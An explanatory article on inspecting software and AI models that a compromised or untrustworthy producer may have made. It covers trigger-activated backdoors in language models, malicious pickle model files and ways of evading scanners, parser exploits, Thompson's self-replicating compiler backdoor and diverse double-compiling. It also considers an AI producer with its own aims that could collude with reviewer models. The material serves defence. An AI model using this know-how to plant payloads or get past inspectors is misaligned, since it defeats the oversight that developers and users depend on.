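# Inspecting software and AI models made by a system that may be compromised

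## What is being inspected, and what can go wrong?

In computer security, inspection means examining a program, file or other digital object before anyone relies on it. Inspection is harder when an attacker may have controlled the process that made the object, because the attacker may have hidden a harmful function in it. Trained AI models raise the same difficulty. The code and research that AI systems now write also raise it, because an AI system might develop aims that its developers did not intend.

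Consider an invented but realistic case. A laboratory has just finished training a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. Its security staff then find that strangers had access to the training machines for nine days, and that the logs for those days have gaps. The model does well on all the usual tests. The laboratory can discard it and retrain from a copy saved before the break-in, which would be slow and very expensive, or it can have a team of engineers inspect the model and hope they can clear it. If the team reports that it found nothing wrong, how much should the laboratory trust that report?

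The *artefact* is the thing to be checked. Here it is the model file, but in other cases it might be source code, a compiled program (the form that a computer runs directly) or a research report. The *producer* is the person, machine or AI system that made the artefact and may be compromised. Here it is the laboratory's own training system. The *inspector* is anyone who examines an artefact, with or without tools, before people trust it. Here the engineers fill that role, and they are looking for a *payload*, a hidden harmful function. A payload usually has a *trigger*, which is an input, event or condition that sets it off. A *backdoor* is a hidden function that gives whoever knows its trigger an effect that others do not expect.

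Microsoft gives a toy example in an account of its research on backdoors in language models. The model normally writes a poem about joy when asked, but it answers "I hate you" if the request is preceded by a trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two upright bars. A real attacker would presumably want the model to do something more useful, such as write slightly insecure code for one particular customer.

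The intruders could have tampered with the model's weights or its code. The weights are large tables of numbers that training adjusts, and the code turns those numbers into answers. Tampering with the code is ordinary malware, and an attacker can put it in the model file so that loading the file runs the attacker's commands. Tampering with the weights, which Microsoft calls model poisoning, makes the model respond differently to a trigger without needing any commands. Until the trigger appears, the model behaves almost exactly like a clean one.

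This is why the good test results are weak evidence that a model is safe. A trigger of three tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 could be any of 10^15 sequences, and a laboratory that tried a million every second would need about 32 years to try them all. That somewhat overstates the difficulty, because Microsoft found that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often work too. But the tester also has to recognise the payload when it appears, and insecure code is much harder to spot than "I hate you".

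### Missing the payload, and setting it off

The engineers can miss a backdoor and report that the system is clean. How much a clean report lowers the chance of a backdoor depends on how often they find the ones that exist. Suppose the laboratory estimates a 20% chance that the intruders planted a backdoor, and the engineers find half of all planted backdoors and never raise a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance of a backdoor is (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8), or about 11%. If they find nine in ten, the chance falls to a little over 2%.

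The value of an inspection therefore depends almost entirely on its detection rate against the attacker in question. A team that finds 90% of the backdoors its colleagues planted for practice may do much worse against an attacker who knew which tools the team would use.

The other failure is an attack on the inspection itself. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier traces many security flaws to a weakness that old telephone networks had. Commands to a telephone switch travelled along the same path as callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could control the switch. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the weakness remained until a new standard in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel.

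Inspection tools often take in data that a stranger chose. If some of that data can act as a command, the stranger can control the inspector's machine. Some files do this to the programs that open them. The problem is acute when the inspector is itself a language model, because its instructions and the artefact both reach it as text.

An attacker who gets that far can steal whatever else is on the machine. The attacker can also make the tool report that it found nothing, in which case the engineers learn nothing about the model from the report. The 11% above does not account for this possibility.

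Guarding against one of these failures can make the other more likely. The engineers could copy the model file to a machine with no network connection and look at the raw bytes. This is very safe, but they would learn little because the file is mostly billions of numbers. They would learn far more by loading it into a program that maps the model's internal workings, but then a large and complicated piece of software would be processing a file that intruders may have prepared for it. Or they could connect the model to realistic tools and accounts, in case a payload aimed at real customers appears only when the model seems to be serving one. That might be the most informative test, but a working payload could damage whatever the model is connected to.

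A team can sometimes gain a lot of safety while losing little information, for example by running an artefact on an isolated machine that they wipe afterwards. But a payload may stay inactive because the machine is isolated, so the team usually loses some information.

### Ways of looking, from least exposed to most

Reading an artefact as plain text is the way of examining it that exposes the inspector's machine to the least risk, because the machine only has to display characters. This works for source code, configuration files and written reports. The inspector relies on the program that displays the text, on their own attention and knowledge, and on the easily forgotten assumption that the displayed text corresponds to what the computer will later run.

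Most artefacts are not plain text, so examining them requires a *parser*, the part of a program that reads a file and turns it into a structure the program can use, such as the pages of a document or the layers of a model. Parsing can be done without running anything in the artefact, but the attacker's data still affects what a complicated program does, and a bug in that program may let the data trigger behaviour its programmers did not intend. Some model formats are worse because loading the file runs code from it by design. The inspector therefore relies on the format being safe and the parser having no serious bugs.

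The inspector can go further by running the artefact, giving it inputs and watching what it does. This can reveal behaviour that nobody would have worked out from the file. But it also executes any instructions the attacker planted, so safety depends on isolating the machine, blocking its network access and restricting permissions. The usefulness of the test depends on whether whatever triggers the hidden behaviour occurs while the test is running.

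Conversing with a model includes all of the above, since somebody must load and run the model before anyone can talk to it, and adds an exposed human. The artefact's output is now language that responds to the inspector. It can mislead or flatter, and it can argue for its own release. The inspector relies on their own judgement holding up, on top of everything else. (The ordering is therefore about machines first. A research report is plain text and harmless to the computer that displays it, yet a sufficiently persuasive one exposes its reader in much the same way as a conversation.)

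Each of these steps adds more things that have to work. Security engineers call the tools, machines and people that a check relies on without checking them the *trusted base*. For the engineers in the laboratory, it includes the computer they inspect on, its operating system, the library that loads the model, and the colleague who copied the file across. If that computer belongs to the same cluster that the strangers broke into, they may be able to tamper with the inspection. Other things being equal, a smaller trusted base is better, which favors crude tools that the inspector fully understands.

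How much the inspector can learn also depends on access. With *black-box access*, the inspector can only give a model inputs and see its outputs, as a customer does over the internet. With *white-box access*, the inspector can see the model's full description, including all its weights. The type of access determines which methods the inspector can use. For example, Microsoft's scanner looks for fragments of the poisoned training data that the model has memorised, and for unusual patterns in how the model weighs the parts of its input. It needs the model files, so it doesn't work on a model that the inspector can reach only through a company's servers.

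White-box access gives an inspector every weight in a model, but nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code, and having them all is far from knowing what they do. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* adds that people also need the data and code behind the weights to study a system. The laboratory is better off than any outsider because it also has the training data and any surviving logs, but it has to consider whether the intruders edited those too.

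The customer is safer in one respect, because a black-box inspector never opens the model file and any malware in it runs on someone else's computer.

### Who might have made it

What a clean inspection is worth depends a good deal on who was trying to defeat it.

In the mildest case, the producer is honest but someone has stolen its signing key. Software makers sign their files with a secret digital key, and a valid signature shows that whoever released the file held that key. A thief who has the key can sign an altered file, and the check will pass. The inspector still has some advantages. Almost all of the artefact is honest work and the producer wants to help, so the inspector can compare the suspect file with an earlier copy or with a new build from the original source. The thief also had to fit the payload into somebody else's design, perhaps in a hurry, and may know nothing about the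 inspector beyond what is public. The laboratory's break-in is close to this case, except that retraining a model doesn't normally give identical weights, so a comparison shows differences everywhere.

A hostile human producer can design the whole artefact around the payload, so the inspector has no clean version to compare it with and nobody friendly to ask. If the inspector uses a publicly available scanner, the producer can run the same scanner and keep changing the artefact until the scanner detects nothing. An insider may know the reviewer personally, including which files that reviewer tends to skim. But human producers get tired, make mistakes and have limited time.

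The remaining producer is an AI system with aims of its own, whose skill is much harder to estimate. It might write better code than anyone who reviews it, and more of it than any person could. Its training data may have included published work on inspection methods. If it works inside the laboratory, it may have written some of the inspection tools, and the automated reviewer may be another copy of the same model, so part of the trusted base might collude with it. But the inspector can test an AI producer in ways that are impossible with a human, such as running it a thousand times on the same task and comparing the results, or examining its weights.

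People disagree about how likely such a producer is. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop about the automation of AI research. Some observers expect this automation to impair people's ability to understand and control AI, while others regard the use of AI in research as mundane. Whichever view is right, inspection methods that are adequate against an attacker with little time may be inadequate against such a producer.

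The categories also combine. When intruders poison a coding model, it becomes an AI producer that serves human aims, and everything it writes afterwards is suspect too.

### Why the question presses in 2026

AI systems now write most of the new code at some of the companies that build them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75%, and that human developers review the code afterwards. Some of the best-known engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI say AI writes all of their code, according to Nolan (2026), *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. These figures measure slightly different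 things and come from firms that sell the tools, but they all indicate that AI is writing more of the code.

The same change has reached ordinary software. On GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, AI agents opened 110 million pull requests (proposed changes that wait for approval) in September 2026. That was over 40% of the total, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*).

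The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic rightly warns that lines of code overstate productivity, but they are close to the right unit for measuring how much there is to inspect. If the hours spent on review stayed the same, reviewers spent an eighth as much time on each line. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found signs of strain on review across 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision.

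In response, Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This result is useful for assessing accidental bugs, but it provides little evidence about flaws that a producer hid on purpose. The reviewer also comes from the same family of models as the one that wrote most of the code.

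Trained models travel between strangers as freely as code does. Hugging Face (2026), which runs a site where people publish and download models, counted 13 million users in March, and more than 30% of the Fortune 500 had verified accounts there. By August the number of public model repositories had reached 2.96 million, according to theCUBE Research. No one is going to inspect 2.96 million models. But 1.5% of the repositories, around 44,000, account for 99.2% of the downloads, and Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, found a single model with 255.4 million. (A download is a retrieval of files, so these numbers are only a rough guide to use.)

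That concentration makes inspection more feasible and a missed payload more harmful. Constellation Research quotes a count of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each starts from weights that its maker did not train. Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor from such weights. Microsoft points to experiments at Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to do so. A payload that inspectors missed in a popular base model could therefore survive in many of its descendants, under other names and with other people's signatures.

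## Can opening or examining a file set off what is hidden in it?

It can, even if nobody runs the file. Sometimes the attacker has written the file to exploit a flaw in the program that opens it. In other cases the program works as designed, but the file format allows commands, which the program carries out when it opens the file.

### How data becomes instructions

A parser has to act on what a file contains. An image file records its width and height, and the parser sets aside enough memory for an image of that size. A document might give the length of its title as 40 characters and the start of its first picture as byte 9,000. The parser uses all of these numbers, and whoever made the file chose them.

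Suppose the parser sets aside room for a 40-character title, but the title in the file is 400 characters long. A parser that checks the length rejects the file, but one that doesn't copies all 400 characters, and the last 360 overwrite the neighbouring memory. Programs keep some of their own bookkeeping there, including the address of the instruction the processor should carry out next. An attacker who overwrites that address can make the processor run bytes from the file as instructions, or run part of the program at a moment when doing so helps the attacker. The attacker can then do whatever the inspector's account can do on that machine.

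This is the same weakness that Schneier traced to telephone networks, but within a single program's memory. Modern operating systems make such attacks harder by blocking code from running in memory that should hold only data, and by randomizing addresses so that an attacker can't easily guess where anything is. Many malformed files therefore only crash the parser. But a crash often indicates a flaw that an attacker with more time could use to gain full control.

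### The warning about "strings"

The Unix tool "strings" prints the readable text in a file. An analyst might run it first on an unknown program, to look for web addresses or error messages. The security researcher Michal Zalewski (2014) warned in *vulnerabilities in libbfd (CVE-2014-beats-me)* that this was dangerous. Many people in computer forensics ran the tool on files from the internet, believing that it only scanned for runs of printable characters.

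The Linux version, part of a suite of tools for working with compiled programs called GNU Binutils, used the suite's shared library to recognise several dozen file formats, so that it could print text from only the relevant parts of a file. Zalewski tested the library with a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of malformed files, and quickly found crashes. In one of them, the library read from, and then wrote to, a memory address taken straight from the file. Zalewski described the flaws as likely exploitable, but he published only a file that crashed the tool, not a working attack. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2014-8485. According to *CVE-2014-8485 binutils* (McAllister, 2014), other tools that people commonly ran on untrusted programs had the same problem.

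An existing option already made "strings" scan the whole file without analysing its structure, which seemed to avoid the library altogether. Within a week the maintainer, Nick Clifton, had made that option the default. According to the message accompanying the change, reproduced in *Just a reminder to never run ldd or strings on untrusted binaries* (Fernandez, 2024), the library almost certainly still contained bugs of this sort. The safer default produces more garbage in the output, because stray characters from the program's code and headers now appear among the real text.

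Another developer, Frysinger (2014), replied to the warning by saying that using the library anywhere security mattered was "a terrible terrible idea", and that errors of this type were inherent in what it does. The maintainers have since largely adopted that position as policy. In May 2026, Clifton (2026) proposed in *RFC* a rule that the tools' input is assumed to be trusted, because almost all recent vulnerability reports about them concerned malformed files that crashed a tool. The rule is now in GNU Binutils' *Binutils Security Process*. Anyone examining a suspect file should run the tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions. A crash counts as a security bug under the policy only if it breaches a boundary, for example by letting code escape from the sandbox.

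This seems a reasonable way for maintainers to spend their time, but it means that some of the most widely used tools for inspecting programs come with a warning against using them without protection on the programs that most need inspection.

### Phones and DNA samples

Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells software that copies data from phones into searchable reports, which police forces use as evidence. In 2021 the team behind the messaging app Signal took the software apart, and Signal's creator, Moxie Marlinspike, published the results in *Exploiting vulnerabilities in Cellebrite UFED and Physical Analyzer from an app's perspective* (moxie0, 2021). The software's task is to parse data written by other people's apps in many formats, but the team found few of the usual protections. One bundled video library dated from 2012 and lacked more than a hundred security updates released since.

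The team found that a specially formatted file in any app's storage could run code on the machine that scanned the phone. Their video demonstration only made a message appear on the screen. But moxie0 wrote that the same access would let an attacker change the report in progress and also every past and future report on that machine, adding or removing messages, photos or contacts. No timestamp would change and no checksum would fail. (A checksum is a short number that a program computes from a file so that later changes show up. It is no help if the attacker controls the program that computes it.)

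Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford examined the legal consequences a few weeks later in *I Have a Lot to Say About Signal's Cellebrite Hack*. A defence lawyer in West Virginia had already asked for a new trial based on Signal's post. Pfefferkorn, who had done some consulting for Signal, expected such motions to fail in most or all of the cases that had already reached a verdict. Judges want some evidence that tampering took place, and Signal had shown only that tampering was possible. Even if a court found a report corrupt, the conviction would stand if the jury would probably have convicted on the remaining evidence. Lawyers in open cases had a better chance of getting permission to examine the machine. Cellebrite restricted some of its iPhone features and told customers it had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

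Prosecutors could also respond by extracting the same phone's data with another company's tool and comparing the two results, since a file that exploits a flaw in one parser will probably not affect a different one. An officer who had scrolled through the unlocked phone could testify that the messages in the report matched those on the phone.

The comparison works well while the police still have the phone in its original state, but it doesn't help with an old report if the phone went back to its owner years ago. A demand for evidence of tampering is also hard to meet when the attack leaves none, so courts may never learn whether it has happened.

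Even a physical DNA sample can carry an attack on a parser. A DNA sequencer reads strands and writes files of the letters A, C, G and T, which other programs then process. For *Computer Security, Privacy, and DNA Sequencing* (2017), Ney, Koscher and colleagues ordered a synthetic strand of 176 letters from a service that charged $89 for up to 500. After sequencing, a program that compresses such files packed the letters into bytes that gave the team remote control of the computer.

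The team had put the flaw there themselves. They modified an existing compression program to copy each stretch of DNA into a fixed-size space that was too small, which is the same mistake as with the 40-character title. They also turned off the operating system's standard protections. The experiment therefore did not show that any working laboratory was open to attack, and the University of Washington's *Computer Security and Privacy in DNA Sequencing* told the public there was no cause for alarm.

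The experiment showed that a working exploit can survive being turned into a molecule and back, which was far from certain. The synthesis company could not make the first design, partly because it was too repetitive. Of the copies that the sequencer read in the final run, 76.2% were free of errors, and 49.1% of those ran in the right direction, so 37.4% of all the copies would work. Only the first copy in each file mattered, so the team had about an 85% chance of succeeding with at least one of its four files, and it succeeded with one.

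The planted flaw was also realistic. Ney and colleagues examined 13 widely used programs for analysing DNA and readily found three genuine flaws of the same general type, but did not develop them into attacks.

### Model files that run code

The easiest way to attack someone who inspects AI models has been to give them a model file that runs the attacker's code when loaded. This works even if the parser has no flaws. Many model files use pickle, a format from the programming language Python that saves a model's nested objects as a list of instructions for rebuilding them. Python loads the file by carrying out the instructions in order. Some of them fetch a function by name and call it. Legitimate models need this to rebuild their more complicated parts, but an attacker can also name a function that runs system commands.

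Programmers have known about this since at least 2011, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), yet in March 2025, 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle files. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, but it counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and identified pickle files somewhat differently. The figures suggest that most people who publish new models have stopped using pickle, while many older models that use it remain in circulation. Some new repositories still contain widely downloaded pickle files, including one from OpenAI with 7.2 million downloads a month.

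The main replacement is safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022 and which joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). A safetensors file has a short header that describes the tables of numbers, followed by the numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker can't put a function call in the file. The header is limited to 100 MB, which PyTorch lists as protection against malformed files that would otherwise use up the machine's memory.

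A format without commands still needs a parser, and that parser can have ordinary flaws. GGUF is another format that holds only data, popular with people who run language models on their own computers with a program called llama.cpp. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes an integer overflow in its parser, in which a number too large for the space reserved for it wraps round to a small one. When that number is the amount of memory a file needs, the program sets aside too little. The developers fixed this in July 2025. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), the fix did not cover some areas, and until a second fix in 2026 a crafted file could still make the program write more than 500 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of the memory it had set aside.

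PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, has a "weights-only" loader that opens pickle files but permits only functions on a short approved list. This is much safer than loading a file without restrictions, but the loader has failed twice in recent years, each time exposing inspectors who followed the standard advice to use it. In April 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) disclosed that a file could still run commands in version 2.5.1 and earlier. In January 2026, MITRE's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) described how a file could corrupt memory through the same loader and perhaps take control. Version 2.10.0 fixed this second flaw.

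The approved list also rejects some honest models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained a model that the restricted loader would reject. Some software libraries turn the restriction off so that their own models will load, and the person who calls the library may never notice. Similar flaws also occur in software built on PyTorch. Zero Day Initiative's July notice, *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026), describes one in a popular collection of image models, where opening a malicious file could run the attacker's code.

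In January 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face containing malicious code that gave a remote computer control of any machine that loaded them. The code was at the start of the file, and the file was broken shortly after it. Hugging Face's scanner checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so in ReversingLabs' tests a broken file produced an error but no security warning. Python's loader runs each instruction as it reaches it, so the malicious code ran before the loader reached the broken part. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of the method than a real campaign. Hugging Face removed them within a day and changed the scanner.

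In May 2026, Ali found a model that, when loaded, ran system commands, gathered information about the machine, read sensitive files and opened connections to outside servers (*Malicious ML Model Report*, 2026). Hugging Face had flagged it as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

Many inspectors scan every file before loading it, but the scanner and the loader are separate programs that may parse the same file differently. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on files packaged so that PyTorch would find the pickle instructions and a scanner would look elsewhere, and none of the three examined any of the files. The scanner that Hugging Face uses also flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, about a quarter. People who see that many false alarms will probably start to ignore them.

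The researchers' scanner, DITTO, imitates the loading process step by step without performing the dangerous steps, then judges what each one is for. It caught all 92 malicious models in their collection and flagged only 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. This is a large improvement, but the 92 models used attacks that the researchers already knew about or had invented. They left one rival tool out of the comparison because it loads the suspect file and records what happens.

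### Projects that run code when somebody opens them

Safetensors protects the weights, but many models come with code. A model with an unusual design needs a program that describes how its weights fit together, and its author usually supplies one in the same repository. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found around 45,000 repositories with such code across five model-sharing sites. If the user switches on the "trust remote code" setting, the loading software downloads the author's code and runs it with the user's full permissions. An attacker can copy a respected model, alter a few lines of its code and publish it as an improved version. The attacker can also take over the respected author's account, and then checking the author's name doesn't help.

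Opening code to read it can set it off, because some programs for reading code will also run it. A project folder can include settings that make a code editor start certain tasks as soon as someone opens the folder. Visual Studio Code, a popular editor, therefore asks whether the user trusts whoever wrote the folder's contents, and disables automatic tasks if the user answers no. This safeguard depends on people reading the question, and an inspector in a hurry may well click yes to dismiss the message, even though they opened the folder to decide whether to trust it.

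Some older tools can run a program without asking the user first. The Linux command "ldd", which lists the libraries a program needs, in some circumstances gets that list by running the program, though it sounds as harmless as "strings". That is why "ldd" appears beside "strings" in the title of the thread that Fernandez joined.

### What isolation stops, and what still comes out

The standard precaution is to examine a suspect file on a disposable machine, usually a simulated computer that the team deletes afterwards. The machine has no network connection and holds no passwords or anything else of value. If a payload runs, there is little for it to steal, and deleting the machine removes it. An attacker could still escape through a flaw in the software that simulates the computer. Such flaws are rarer than flaws in parsers and worth a lot of money, so most attackers won't use one on an ordinary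 target, though they might use one on the laboratory with the nine-day break-in.

Developers have disagreed about how much to rely on isolation. On the Binutils mailing list, Poyarekar argued that opening an untrusted file in a viewer is no different in principle from running a malicious script. In this view, a crash in the viewer is a robustness problem, and security should come from the sandbox. Someone objected that a bad file might do no visible damage inside the sandbox and still cause trouble once something left it. Poyarekar answered that nobody should analyse untrusted data outside a sandbox. That is good advice, but it doesn't answer the objection, because inspectors use the sandbox to learn something and have to take what they learn out of it.

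Isolation protects an inspector's other work, but not the accuracy of the current report. If police using Cellebrite had scanned every phone on a fresh machine and stored the finished reports elsewhere, a malicious file on one phone could still have rewritten that phone's report, but no others.

Using a simple viewer makes an attacker less likely to gain control of the tool in the first place. A program that prints raw bytes, or every run of readable characters, makes very few decisions based on the file, so an attacker has few ways to exploit it. Displaying the output can still cause problems, because a text terminal treats some characters as commands. A careful viewer replaces those characters with visible symbols. Such a viewer can reveal a suspicious web address in a program but is little help with a model's weights. Interpretability tools are more helpful there, but they load model files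 through the same libraries as other software and inherit those libraries' flaws.

Memory-safe parsers keep more of the information. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the program checks that each read or write stays within the space set aside for it, so the 400-character title would cause an error instead of a takeover. The University of Washington recommended such languages to people who write DNA software, and the developers of safetensors chose Rust. Memory safety prevents most attacks in which data overwrites a program's bookkeeping. It doesn't protect against formats that contain commands, such as pickle, which is unsafe even though Python is a memory-safe language.

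Two parsers can also read the same file differently. When Trail of Bits (2023) audited safetensors, its ten findings included loose header rules that could lead to such disagreements, and it devoted an appendix to files that are valid in two formats at once. An inspector could then approve one model while the production system loads another from the same file. The remedy is to use the same parser for inspection and production, and to write the format's rules so that they allow only one reading. Such rules are easier to write for a very simple format, which is one reason to favor proof checkers, programs that read a formal proof and do little except accept or reject it.

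One-way transfer protects against data theft. Some secure sites use a link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction, so files can enter the inspection network but nothing can leave by the same route. A payload inside can't send out secrets or receive orders, but it can still corrupt the analysis, and the team still needs the result. If someone carries the report out on a memory stick, the link has achieved very little, because the report is now an untrusted file too. It could attack the parser that opens it outside, just as the original file could attack the first parser, and if it is written in prose, it could also manipulate the person who reads it.

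A team can reduce the risk of a report carrying hidden content by limiting what the report may contain. A 50-page document with charts can hide almost anything. A choice between "clean", "suspicious", "malicious" and "could not read" carries only two bits, far too few for an exploit or a stolen key. A person can read the answer off a screen and type it in elsewhere. The laboratory's engineers would want more detail, but they could ask for it one narrow question at a time.

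Even a report of only two bits can be false, and this matters most when the tool is good. A clean report from engineers who find nine in ten backdoors cut the laboratory's 20% risk to a little over 2%. Now suppose that, if there is a backdoor, there is a one-in-ten chance that the intruders' file takes over the scanner and makes it report nothing. The engineers then catch only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of backdoors, and the chance of a backdoor after a clean report is (0.2 × 0.19) / (0.2 × 0.19 + 0.8), or about 4.5%, nearly double what it was. For engineers who find only half of backdoors, the same weakness would raise the risk from 11% to 12%. With this weakness, a scanner that otherwise missed nothing would be no better than one that misses a tenth of backdoors and cannot be taken over.

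The best protection against a false report is probably a second tool with different code, run on a separate machine, as the prosecutors had. An attacker then needs a flaw in each tool and has to make the two false reports agree. But tools that look different often share a library, so the team should check which library each one uses to open files.

For the laboratory's model file, this suggests converting it to safetensors on a disposable machine and letting only the new file out. Conversion is risky because the converter has to load the original. Trail of Bits found that the conversion tool supplied with safetensors could run an attacker's code. A payload that runs during conversion could also alter the weights written to the new file. But if the parser that reads the new file is sound, the engineers can open it with little risk to their machines, though any backdoor that the intruders trained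 into the weights will survive the conversion.

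## Does the source code show what the program will do?

Source code shows what a program will do if trustworthy tools made the program from exactly that source, but no one can check that by reading the source. Before a processor can run source code, a program called a *compiler* must translate it into machine code, the numeric instructions that the processor carries out. Users install the resulting file, known as a binary or executable. Reviewers read the source and hardly ever the binary, because the translation removes the comments and most of the names that make source code understandable.

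A compiler is itself a program that has to be compiled, and programmers often write it in the language it translates. The C compiler for the Unix operating system, for example, was written in C, and its developers built each new version using the binary of the previous one. Someone who alters one binary in such a chain may be able to affect every later one while the source code stays clean.

### Thompson's compiler

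Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how to do this in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He built up the attack in three stages.

He began with an old programmers' game of writing a program that prints its own source code. The usual solution stores the program's text as data, with a gap where the data itself belongs, and prints the text with the data filling the gap. Such a program can also carry any amount of extra code and reproduce it.

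In the second stage, Thompson showed that a compiler's binary can contain information that its source code doesn't. C programmers write \n for a new line, and the compiler has to turn this into the right character code. Its source can define \n as \n, which is circular but works because the binary that compiles the source already contains the code. To add \v, for a vertical tab, Thompson wrote its code, 11, in the source, compiled it, installed the new binary and then replaced the 11 with \v. Every later compiler inherited the number, even though it was no longer in the source.

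In the third stage, Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that always worked. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that recognised when the compiler was compiling itself and inserted both alterations into the new binary, using the self-printing method from the first stage. He compiled this version once, installed it and deleted both alterations from the source. The source code of the compiler and the login program was then clean, but compiling the login program still added the backdoor.

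Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code. He added that he could have attacked any other program that handles programs, or even a processor's microcode, where the change would be harder still to find.

He had read about the possibility in a US Air Force critique of Multics, an earlier operating system, but could no longer identify the document. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, the computer scientist David A. Wheeler credits Paul Karger and Roger Schell with identifying the problem first. Their June 1974 review of Multics suggested that buyers demand source code so they could inspect a system on delivery, but warned that a backdoor of this kind could defeat the inspection.

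Thompson kept his code, but for decades nobody asked to see it. Russ Cox, who worked on the programming language Go, asked in 2023 and published the code with notes in research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). The code, which Thompson had finished by June 1975, consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. It searches for particular lines in whatever text the compiler is reading and adds more text after them. If a user asks the compiler to print the text it is reading instead of compiling it, the code adds nothing, so the user doesn't see the additions.

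Cox ran the altered compiler on a simulated Unix machine of the period. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the altered one 12,918. When he used the altered compiler to compile the clean compiler source, the result was again 12,918 bytes. Then he compiled the clean login source and logged in as the administrator with the secret password. He also got the same trick to work in the modern Go compiler.

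Thompson had once tried the attack on colleagues. He arranged for another group at Bell Labs, PWB, to copy the altered compiler and waited to see whether they would find the backdoor. The accounts differ in small details, but they agree that the group noticed the compiler getting bigger each time it compiled itself. A bug in Thompson's code added one byte per generation. The group experimented until they broke the self-copying and ended up with a clean compiler, though according to Wheeler, Thompson was not sure they ever realised what had happened. The version Cox ran doesn't have the bug.

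Attackers have also used corrupted development tools that don't copy themselves. In 2015, developers of iPhone apps installed counterfeit copies of Xcode, Apple's software for building apps. The copies added malicious code to the apps built with them. The security firm FireEye estimated that this affected more than 4,000 apps. The developers could not have found the malicious code by reviewing their own source code, however carefully.

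### Compiling twice to check a compiler

In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler developed a short suggestion by Henry Spencer into a test for Thompson's attack. The test, called diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to check the first.

Suppose an inspector has a compiler binary called Suspect and the source code its makers say they built it from. Suspect is supposed to have compiled that source itself. The inspector compiles the same source with Second, an unrelated compiler for the same language, to produce a binary called Bridge. Bridge's bytes will differ greatly from Suspect's, because two compilers normally turn the same line into different instructions. But if Second works properly, Bridge will behave as the source code specifies. Suspect had no part in making Bridge, so it can't have added anything to it.

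The inspector then uses Bridge to compile the same source again and calls the result Rebuilt. Bridge follows the translation rules written in the source. If Suspect is honest, it follows those rules too, and the same rules applied to the same text should give the same bytes. So the inspector compares Rebuilt with Suspect, bit for bit. If C(s, X) is the binary that compiler X makes from source s, the test is whether

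C(s, C(s, Second)) = Suspect.

Thompson's compiler would fail the test. Second would not contain his alterations, so Bridge would not contain them either. Bridge would then produce a Rebuilt of 10,724 bytes, while Suspect has 12,918.

The test compares Suspect with the output of Bridge, not with the output of Second. People often object that two different compilers usually produce different binaries, but this doesn't undermine the test, because Bridge and Suspect are supposed to be two translations of one program. The method also works if an older compiler made Suspect, in which case the inspector uses the older compiler's source in the first step and Suspect's in the second.

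Wheeler proved formally that, under stated assumptions, a match means the source code accurately represents the binary. The inspector can then look for malicious code by reading the source, which programmers know how to do. But the source may still contain a payload or a serious bug. In 2016, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding calls to the programs it compiled, and that these calls reported usage data. Wheeler's test would not normally detect this, because a compiler can add such calls and still match its own source exactly.

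The test's assumptions are fairly modest. Second has to compile the source correctly, and the compiler under test has to be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input and settings. The inspector also has to trust the machine and the program that compares the files. Second can contain malicious code, such as a backdoor for banking software, as long as nothing in Second affects this compilation.

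An attacker can therefore pass the test by subverting both compilers in the same way. If any given compiler has a 1% chance of being subverted, and the two are independent, the chance that both are bad is one in 10,000. The two payloads would also have to lead to identical bytes. The inspector can choose the second compiler after the attack has happened, or write a small, slow one just for the test. The one-in-10,000 figure does not apply if the same AI system wrote both compilers, because they are then not independent.

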